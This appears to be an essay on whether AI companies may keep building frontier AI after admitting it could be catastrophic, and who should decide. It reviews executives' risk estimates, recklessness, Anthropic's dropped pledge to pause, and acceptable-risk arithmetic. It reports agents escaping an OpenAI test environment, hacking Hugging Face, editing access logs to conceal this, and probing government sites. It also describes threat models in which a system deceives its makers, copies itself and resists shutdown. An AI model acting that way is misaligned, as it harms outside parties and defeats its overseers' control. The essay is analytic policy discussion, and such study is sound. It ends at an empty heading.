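# Continuing to build advanced AI after admitting it could be catastrophic: is it legitimate, and who should decide?

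## What AI developers have said about catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do most of that work, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Leaders of all five have said publicly that the technology could go catastrophically wrong, yet the companies continue to build it. During 2026, whether they may do so and who has the standing to decide became an ordinary political question. One of the people now running these companies had warned of the danger eleven years earlier.

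Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field. A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the breakdown of society, such as an engineered virus that kills fifty million people but that humanity survives. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future, for example to machines, even if everyone lives. An acknowledgement is a developer's public statement that its own kind of work carries either risk.

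Developers name two main routes to catastrophe. One is loss of control, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend and is capable enough to deceive them, copy itself elsewhere and resist shutdown. Many developers expect this danger to grow with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, possibly faster than people can follow. The other is misuse, in which people use a system to cause harm, such as by making a biological weapon or crippling a power grid. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named both to the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. At the same session, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned of loss of control and of AI concentrating power in a few hands, according to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to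 Humanity as a Whole”*. Concentration of power is a kind of misuse that an AI company or a government could commit, so it bears more directly than bioterrorism on who should decide.

### The acknowledgements, 2015 to 2026

Altman published the first of the well-known acknowledgements in 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he headed Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a post on his blog, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a capable enough system could wipe people out without malice, while pursuing some other goal. Programs often achieve the goals they are given in ways nobody predicted, and most goals are easier to reach if the system keeps running and has more resources, including the ones people now use. Altman thought other disasters, such as an engineered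 virus, were more certain to happen, but he ranked machine intelligence above them because it could kill everyone. He guessed that it was still some way off but said he could not put a date on it. In a second part he asked the United States and all other governments to regulate its development, and he thanked Amodei, among others, for reading drafts.

In June 2015, Altman said in a conference interview that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that great companies would be created in the meantime. Galef (2015) reported the remark in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*. In the same interview, Altman said that if he were President Obama, he would put perhaps $100 billion into AI safety research, which suggests that the remark reflected real concern even though it sounds like a joke.

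On 30 May 2023, leaders of several AI companies acknowledged the risk collectively in the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), as well as executives from Microsoft and Google, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made the current technology possible. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement was short enough that people who agreed on little else could sign it. It gives no probability or date, and someone could sign it in good faith while believing that the best response is to build the technology first and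 carefully. Some critics suspected that it was a public relations exercise, or an attempt by established firms to shape regulation in their favour.

In July 2023, Amodei guessed that things would go really well, but with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong, as Fortune (2023) reported. By September 2025 his estimate of the risk was higher. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), an interviewer asked him for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said that he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The first category could include outcomes other than extinction, such as a dictatorship armed with AI, and because the two figures add up to 100%, they leave out any middling outcome. It is therefore safest to read the 25% as Amodei's odds of some kind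 of catastrophe, rather than his odds that everyone dies.

Other company leaders made similar statements that year. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called himself optimistic but said the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". Musk, who has put the risk as high as 20%, thought a good outcome most likely. He added that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to a bad one, because he would at least like to be alive to see it.

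In January 2026 Amodei published an essay of nearly 20,000 words on the dangers of AI. He judged the world to be "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", as quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). He also described the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The word "inevitable" matters coming from a developer, because nobody can be blamed for failing to prevent something that was bound to happen.

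The statements that reached the general public came in September, and the first came from employees. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (getting AI systems to act on the aims their makers intend), backed him in public, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. His figure is lower than Amodei's 25% but starker, because he specifies both the outcome and the period. Neither figure is a measured failure rate, and Axios noted that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand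 for very great uncertainty about something unprecedented.

The chief executives then gave their own warnings. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and eleven days later he told the Security Council that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman told the same meeting that "we could lose control of the future to AI". According to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026), he also warned the industry not to take on too much risk just because the benefits seemed too great to slow down for.

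The last of these statements came from Meta, whose chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on X on 22 November that superintelligence was "arriving" and that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the post at length. Wang was responding to a claim by a mathematician at Anthropic that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859, while working with Claude. Wang reasoned that AI research takes less intelligence than that proof did, so the remaining obstacles to AI systems that improve themselves are specialised know-how and technical infrastructure, not raw intelligence. His argument is weak because it relies on the proof, which Common Dreams described as unverified in its report on his post. On the same day as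 Wang's post, Musk announced that superintelligence had already arrived.

Wang conceded a day later that leaders of other laboratories had said much of this before, but he wanted to add that "this path is not inevitable", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). This contradicts Amodei's position in January. The disagreement matters more here than any difference over percentages, because a company that could act differently has to justify what it does. The timing has also changed greatly since 2015, when Altman wrote about a threat that might be decades away, whereas Wang wrote about the next twelve months.

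### Those who reject the premise

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded the company AMI Labs. He has "zero concerns" about extinction, for several separate reasons.

Yann LeCun told an audience in Paris in September that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, are too limited ever to lead to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). In Seoul a month later, he argued that AI improves gradually and field by field, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over, and that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft (박, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026).

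LeCun also plays down the incident that most alarmed others. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", in enclosures that were "leaky and horribly designed". Finally, he distrusts the people giving the warnings. He blames effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in existential risk, and worries that large firms will use safety rules to keep out new competitors, as El Destape's *Está delirando* reported.

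These reasons vary in strength. If language models are a dead end, the danger from them is limited. But LeCun is himself working on what he hopes will replace them, so his argument only postpones the problem of control, and it then depends on his claim that progress will be gradual. He is partly right about Hugging Face, since the enclosures did fail. Yet nobody had asked the agents to attack an outside company, and they also tried to hide their behaviour by editing access logs, according to HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax*. LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable", but that is reassuring only if the companies are able to prevent them, and he says that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. As for motives, a warning can be self-serving and still be true, and LeCun has a commercial interest too, since he runs one of the new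 competitors.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term and does harm when it dominates public debate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, accepts that AI already causes harm and carries many real risks. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the prediction that it will cause human extinction by 2030. Someone could fully agree with him and still think the companies are taking a risk of catastrophe that they have no right to take.

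President Trump rejected the risk for different reasons. In a series of posts on 14 September 2026, he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to the investigation into his 2016 campaign's ties with Russia. According to NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy*, he argued that the United States must not lose a technological race with China, and that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. These are reasons not to restrain AI companies, but they have no bearing on whether an AI system could escape control. Many people who believe that one could escape also want to stay ahead of China.

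### Three separate questions

Someone who shares LeCun's scepticism would see an AI company as a manufacturer with the usual duties of care. The question of legitimacy is more pressing for those who accept the risk, and most pressing for a company that has announced it. It still applies to sceptics, because if they are wrong, the same people are exposed to the risk.

Arguments on the subject often treat separate questions as one. In a reply to Wang published by Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, said that companies should stop training new frontier models immediately and that democratic government, rather than the industry, should set the agenda. These demands are compatible, but the first is about whether training should continue and the second is about who should decide. A democratic government that set the agenda might well decide to continue.

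Fithian's demand to stop concerns whether the act is morally permissible, whoever performs it. His demand about government concerns legitimacy, which is the standing to make a decision that binds or endangers others, whether or not the decision is a good one. The remaining question is who would decide best, which depends on knowledge, incentives and judgement.

Suppose a company owns a dam above a town and wants to raise the water level to generate more power. Its engineers have studied the wall for thirty years, and they are right that it will hold and that the town would gain from cheaper electricity. Raising the water is then permissible, and the company is the best judge of the matter, but it has no standing to go ahead without the agreement of the townspeople, who would drown if the wall failed. Now suppose instead that the town council, after a proper vote, orders the water raised to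 a level at which the wall will probably burst. The council had the standing to decide, but it decided badly, and nobody should carry out the order. The engineers would have chosen better, but that does not give them the council's authority to decide.

The questions affect one another. A lack of standing can be a reason not to act, and on some theories of legitimacy, a decision-maker's standing depends partly on its competence. But answering one question well does not answer the others. Altman made a version of this point to the Security Council when he said that a company or country that believes only it can be trusted with AI can use that belief to "justify almost anything else". If a company is the most careful builder in the field, that is evidence about who would decide best, but the company still has to show that building is permissible and that it has the right to decide.

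## What follows from admitting the risk

Admitting a danger informs people about it, but how much safer they are depends on what else the person responsible does. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) retell an example from the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a carpool driver finds that the car's back seatbelts are broken. Buchak thinks the driver needs every passenger's permission to drive with them broken, but nobody's permission to arrive late because she was fixing them.

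The driver has other options, which help the passengers in different ways. If she only discloses the fault, the passengers know about it, though perhaps too late to do anything. If she warns them before they get in, they can take the bus. Mending the belts or driving slowly reduces the risk itself. Promising to pay for any injuries compensates survivors but doesn't make anyone less likely to be hurt. Getting permission also leaves the danger unchanged, but the passengers then accept it by choice. If she leaves the car at home, she removes the risk but also gives up the journey.

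AI companies disclose a good deal about the dangers of their models, and in 2026 their leaders also warned about them. But someone who hears that AI might kill everyone can't get out of its way. The warning can protect her only indirectly, if voters, legislators or regulators act on it in time. Compensation suits some AI harms, such as a cyberattack on a hospital. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi, Amodei says he wants AI companies to stay liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. After an extinction, though, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A developer can protect people from the worst outcomes only by reducing the risk or by stopping development.

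### The charge of recklessness

Some critics think that an acknowledgement makes it worse to continue. Their argument has four steps:

1. Knowingly exposing other people to a grave and unjustified risk is reckless.
2. The developer knows that its work exposes other people to a grave risk.
3. That risk is unjustified.
4. So it is reckless for the developer to continue.

The argument uses criminal law's distinction between recklessness and the less serious fault of negligence. Under the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, a person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and negligent if he should have noticed such a risk but did not. In both cases his conduct must fall far below the standard of a reasonable or law-abiding person. A driver who speeds past a school because she missed the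 sign may be negligent. If she saw the sign and the children and kept speeding, she is reckless.

In a company it can be hard to establish who knew what. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian while a test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supervising it. Clatterbuck and colleagues recount that Uber had switched off an automatic braking system, which federal investigators said would probably have prevented the crash, and that Vasquez believed it was on. People who worked on the cars had reportedly warned that they were not ready for the road. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to a lesser crime. Publicly acknowledging a risk makes it harder for a company to shift the blame to lower-level workers. A company whose chief executive has warned the UN Security Council about the technology can hardly claim that its leaders were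 unaware of the danger.

Amodei might still dispute the second step, because he says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic makes the total risk from AI smaller than it would be without the company. But a firefighter who burns a strip of forest to stop a larger fire exposes the nearby houses to her own fire, even if she is right about the larger fire and so justified in imposing the risk. Amodei's objection therefore applies to the third step.

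Admitting a risk never proves recklessness by itself, because the legal definition of recklessness requires the risk to be unjustifiable. A surgeon who knows that an operation has a 25% chance of killing the patient is not reckless if the patient would otherwise die and has agreed to it, but she would be reckless to take the same risk to straighten the nose of someone who had not agreed. Besides pointing to the admission, a critic has to show that the risk is too large for the benefits, that a safer route leads to the same benefits, or that the people in danger benefit too little. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, sets a demanding standard by which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

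Developers have a serious argument from AI's benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Clatterbuck and colleagues make a related objection, that Buchak's example counts the harm of exposing people to a bad outcome but ignores the harm of depriving them of a good one. The client of an over-cautious financial planner, they point out, has a real complaint. These arguments work better against never building AI than against building it slowly. If careful work delays a cure by two years, some patients will die waiting, and a developer has to weigh those deaths against the reduction in risk for everyone, including the patients.

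Some leaders in the industry have already conceded part of the third step. Amodei wrote in September that "building it too fast is reckless". *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Both accept that some pace would be irresponsible, so the remaining disagreement is about which pace. A developer's sincerity does not settle that question, just as in a criminal jury trial the jury, not the defendant, decides whether a risk was justified.

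### Whether silence would be worse

It would be odd if a company became more blameworthy by telling the truth. If two companies take identical risks and only one discloses them, both put the public in equal danger. Calling the one that disclosed them reckless because of its disclosure would teach other companies to keep quiet.

If a company that admits the risk is reckless to keep building, it is reckless because it knows about the risk, and its admission is only evidence of that knowledge. A company that knows the same things but stays silent is just as reckless, and it also wrongs the public by hiding the danger. A company can't avoid blame by refusing to investigate either, because courts often treat a person who deliberately avoids learning the truth as though he knew it. So a company that admits the risk behaves better than one that conceals it, even though the admission makes its critics'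 case easier to make.

Candour also lets society respond, as it did in 2026. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. They could not have got much attention for it if every AI developer had called the technology harmless. President Trump, however, heard the same warnings and rejected them.

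This defence of candour works only if people have time to respond, and the developer controls much of that time. A driver who tells her passengers that the seat belts are broken as she pulls away has told the truth, but she has left them no chance to get out. A warning also needs detail. Telling legislators that AI could kill everyone gives them a reason to worry, but almost no guidance on what to require. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, responds to Jacob Coxon's accusations by asking which decisions endangered people, what the evidence is and which safeguards would help. It is fair to ask a chief executive the same questions.

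### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A developer can give its warnings more weight by promising in advance to act on them. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. The first version set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

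On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer contained the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that because the overall risk depends on every developer, a careful one that paused while the others went ahead would let those with the weakest protections set the pace, and would lose its own ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

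The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic makes recommendations for the industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and, every three to six months, a Risk Report in which it has to explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. This improves disclosure because the company must publish its answer to the third step of the recklessness argument.

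Anthropic's reasoning for dropping its promise to pause has some merit, since a pause that only gave the lead to a careless rival might leave everyone worse off. But a promise to pause is most useful when competition is fierce, because a company with no rivals would lose little by pausing. Anthropic also dropped the promise before it faced the situation it feared, which it admitted "has not yet arisen". Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on thezvi, that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. Changing a policy openly is more honest than secretly ignoring it, but a promise gives people little protection if the company can cancel it when keeping it looks likely to hurt its business.

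Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). This does not require it to pause. Later that month, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

The loss of the pledge could matter soon. One of the policy's danger thresholds is reached when AI could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the speedup, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI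 model over safety concerns* (2026). The estimate does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because METR compared its progress with the previous year, not with 2018 to 2024. At that threshold, the February policy recommends that any developer make a strong case that its models have not acquired dangerous goals. For Anthropic itself, the policy lists security research, fuller records of internal work, alignment tests and Risk Reports, but not a halt.

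### The pauses and delays of 2026

Both leading companies nevertheless paused some of their work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). After similar but less severe incidents, Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

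In September, after further cases of agents going beyond their limits, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026). It then shelved the October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests (Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026).

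On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to working on safety. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

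Outsiders cannot easily tell how much a company gives up by taking these steps. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) raised this question in a comment. Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next six weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that if such a public claim were false, an employee would probably expose it. That is reasonable, but it relies on the conscience of a few people who would be risking their jobs. Investors do not seem to have been troubled. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although share prices move for many reasons.

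These episodes show that a company can drop a pledge to pause and still delay its work. But OpenAI paused after its systems had taken unauthorised actions or failed internal tests, and pausing then is the least to expect from a careful company. In every case the company itself decided what to stop, for how long, and how much improvement was enough to restart.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down but not stop

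Amodei calls his position pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance without halting development. He gave two reasons for it in September. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly through early recursive self-improvement, which he feared could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he thought that more capable agents with equally bad aims could do catastrophic damage, and that within six to twelve months a group of them might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

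In 2023, he saw little point in a slowdown. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thought studying their alignment would teach researchers little about later systems. Today's models show many of the problems researchers need to solve. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. It would also give the public time to debate how to use the technology.

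Amodei calls the November delay of six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he is right about the competition. But six weeks is only about a ninth of a year, the low end of his own estimate of the delay that would help. He does not claim that Anthropic can delay that long on its own, which is why he wants companies and governments to coordinate.

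Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". In his November essay he argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He also denies that the chance of disaster is fixed, since it depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems. This is true, but it makes developers more responsible for the result, because they cannot blame bad luck for a danger they could have reduced.

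Amodei's point about authoritarian states counts much more against a pause by the United States alone than against one that China joins. On thezvi, Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Anthropic had gone some way in this direction in June, when its co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, as Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic can want that option without wanting to use it now, but this leaves open when it would want to use it.

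Amodei says he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that if Anthropic "ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Read literally, this would allow a developer to continue even if it thought disaster was more likely than not, as long as it still believed a safe outcome was possible. Amodei himself has put the chance of things going really badly at 25% without stopping. He may have a stricter condition in mind, such as believing that Anthropic could no longer make the risk small, but he does not state one in that sentence.

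Outsiders also can't easily check whether the condition has come true, because it depends on what Anthropic believes. They can examine some of the evidence behind that belief, for example in the Risk Reports, but no particular test result would oblige Anthropic to change its mind. Mowshowitz could find no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or of how he would discover that it couldn't. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, could help examine the evidence, but Mowshowitz writes that companies have so far given them less access than promised.

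Anthropic might also miss the moment to stop, even if it is sincere. In February the company wrote that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like, according to its version history. Its Responsible Scaling Policy warns that advanced systems might manipulate the evidence people use to judge their safety. The people who would have to conclude that safe AI is impossible also have a great deal to lose by it, since Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November.

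A stopping condition that outsiders could check would name a result they can observe, someone outside the company to judge it, and what the company must then do. The 2023 pledge came closer to this because it tied a pause to particular capabilities and missing safeguards, although Anthropic judged both. January will provide a small test, since anyone will be able to ask whether the delayed training has begun. But Amodei has said the delay will continue if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety, and only Anthropic can say whether it is.

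### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many people doubt that the warnings are sincere. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026) surveys reactions to Amodei's September essay, which ranged from calling it a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale to calling it a proposal nowhere near strong enough. Such warnings could work as marketing by implying that a product dangerous enough to end the world must also be powerful enough to be worth buying. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think Anthropic's June proposal was "a genuine call to slow down".

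Others share LeCun's suspicion of regulatory capture, the use of safety rules against competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich companies could afford the burdens of pacing, and that start-ups would suffer. The Blaze cites a precedent from 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director. The company withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that now looks primitive, for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam.

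The GPT-2 episode shows that developers can overestimate a danger, and repeated false alarms give people a reason to ignore later warnings. But the fears in 2019 were about spam and forgery, so the episode is weak evidence about whether much more capable systems could escape control. The worry about competition is more serious, because a rule that protects the public can also protect established companies. That is a reason to write the rules carefully and to be suspicious of any that would not reduce the danger.

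The charge that Anthropic's warnings are marketing also undermines the charge of recklessness, and a critic cannot make both in their strongest forms. If the company's leaders do not believe the warnings, they are deceiving the public but not knowingly taking a catastrophic risk. If they do believe them, the warnings are not merely advertising. Most likely, they believe in the danger and also notice that talking about it helps the company.

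Emilio Barkett, a researcher at Columbia University, makes a subtler criticism in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), which analyses two essays from 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He found that both mention real risks, but in a way that leaves their optimistic story unchanged, a technique he calls "qualified acknowledgment". Both also make the companies seem essential to a good future without presenting them as businesses that profit from it. Barkett says this is not evidence of bad faith and attributes it largely to the two companies' position. His sample is small, both essays are mainly about AI's benefits, and he makes no claim about whether readers found them persuasive.

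He does propose a useful test of an admission, whether it affects anything that comes after it, such as by narrowing the author's claims or raising a real alternative. Amodei's recent essays do better on this test than his 2024 essay. In September he changed his mind about slowing down, and in November he announced a delay to his company's model. But the November essay still repeats the older pattern. It recalls the "haunting question" of whether to work on AI at all, then answers that the right choices can make the risks very small and that Anthropic helps the industry make them.

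Some people who take the warnings seriously think the companies have said too little. CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* says Anthropic was right to warn about AI that improves itself, but understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them. If that is correct, anyone who dismisses the warnings as salesmanship is underestimating the danger.

### What employees have done

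An employee who thinks the risk is unjustified has to decide whether to keep contributing to it. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and they asked for the ability to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi). The employees may have persuaded their employers, or the request may have been mild enough for a company to accept without giving anything up. Amodei used the letter's title for an essay two months later.

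Coxon resigned instead. That ended his own part in the work but did not stop it, since a company can usually hire someone else. His larger effect was on public opinion. Alberto credits his resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream. The Blaze counters that raising the alarm about AI has become a way to become famous, but it also reports that Coxon withdrew from a planned public event with Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, which someone seeking fame would not usually do.

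Evan Hubinger supported Coxon's warning and stayed at Anthropic to work on alignment. Two people who agree on the size of the danger can make opposite choices if one thinks his work inside the company reduces the risk and the other thinks it mainly helps the company continue. Those who stay can also complain internally. In March, Anthropic published wider channels for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, including an informal one. But it had removed the pledge to pause a month earlier, so an employee who sees Anthropic train a model without adequate safeguards may no longer have a breach to report.

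## How large a risk of catastrophe may be taken

Whether a developer is reckless depends on whether the risk it takes is justified, which depends partly on the size of the risk. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, starts with an easy case. You are in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström writes that you would say no, because you are not insane.

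Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who released OpenAI's GPT-5 the day after the paper's date. The taxi example stipulates a 1% risk, but nobody knows the risk from a new AI model. Far more lives are at stake with AI, and the driver at least asks his passengers for permission. Häggström concludes that Altman has an even stronger duty than the driver to hold back. But he grants that GPT-5 could do much more good than saving five minutes, and this is where the analogy is weakest. If a passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, jumping it might be sensible.

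### Counting expected deaths

Some risks are too small to worry about. Häggström would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10^-30 chance of a fatal crash, because crossing any street is far more dangerous. The acceptable limit for AI must therefore be higher than that, and he considers one in a million. For a model that might kill all 8 billion people, a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000 expected deaths, which is a large number for one product.

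Häggström does not treat the expected 8,000 deaths as decisive, because that figure comes from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Blaise Pascal reasoned this way in the seventeenth century when he argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice involved in believing in God. By this reasoning, almost any far-fetched danger can outweigh everything else. If we also count the people who might live on Earth in future, conservatively estimated at 10^16, the one-in-a-million risk means 10 billion lives lost on average. If we add people who might one day settle other galaxies, even a risk of 10^-30 can mean trillions of lives lost, and nobody could justify crossing the street. Häggström therefore gives the 8,000 deaths "very serious weight" but does not say that taking a one-in-a-million risk is always wrong, or how large the benefits would have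 to be to justify it.

His doubt does not help a developer who puts the risk at 10% or 25%. Patients and surgeons deal with probabilities of that size all the time, and multiplying them by the harm raises no special puzzle.

### A limit of 2%, and how it adds up

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was then working on safety at OpenAI, proposed a number in 2023. He called it his "Faust parameter", after the scholar who sells his soul for knowledge. It is the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he thought it "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%, as Aaronson recalls in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*

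Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the actual risk. His estimate of the chance that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction was also about 2%. He thought it at least as likely that AI would play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured continuing "with extreme caution". The two figures measure different things, and someone could accept a 2% risk but believe that the real one is 20%. The limit also reflects how much he values knowledge. Someone who cares less about the great questions would die in the same catastrophe but has no reason to accept his limit.

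Häggström points out that the limit doesn't cap the total risk if developers apply it to one model at a time. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, and for every new Claude and Gemini. If the risks are independent, humanity's chance of surviving n releases is 0.98^n. The chance of catastrophe reaches about 18% after ten releases and passes 50% at the 35th. To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

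The risks from separate releases are probably not independent. If they all depend on whether today's alignment methods work, ten safe releases are some evidence that the eleventh will be safe, and the total risk grows more slowly than it would if they were independent. That evidence is weaker if the eleventh model is much more capable, because a method that works on models too weak to deceive their developers can fail on a model able to do so. Either way, the limit has to cover the combined risk from every company's releases, which no single company controls.

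### The case for accepting a large risk

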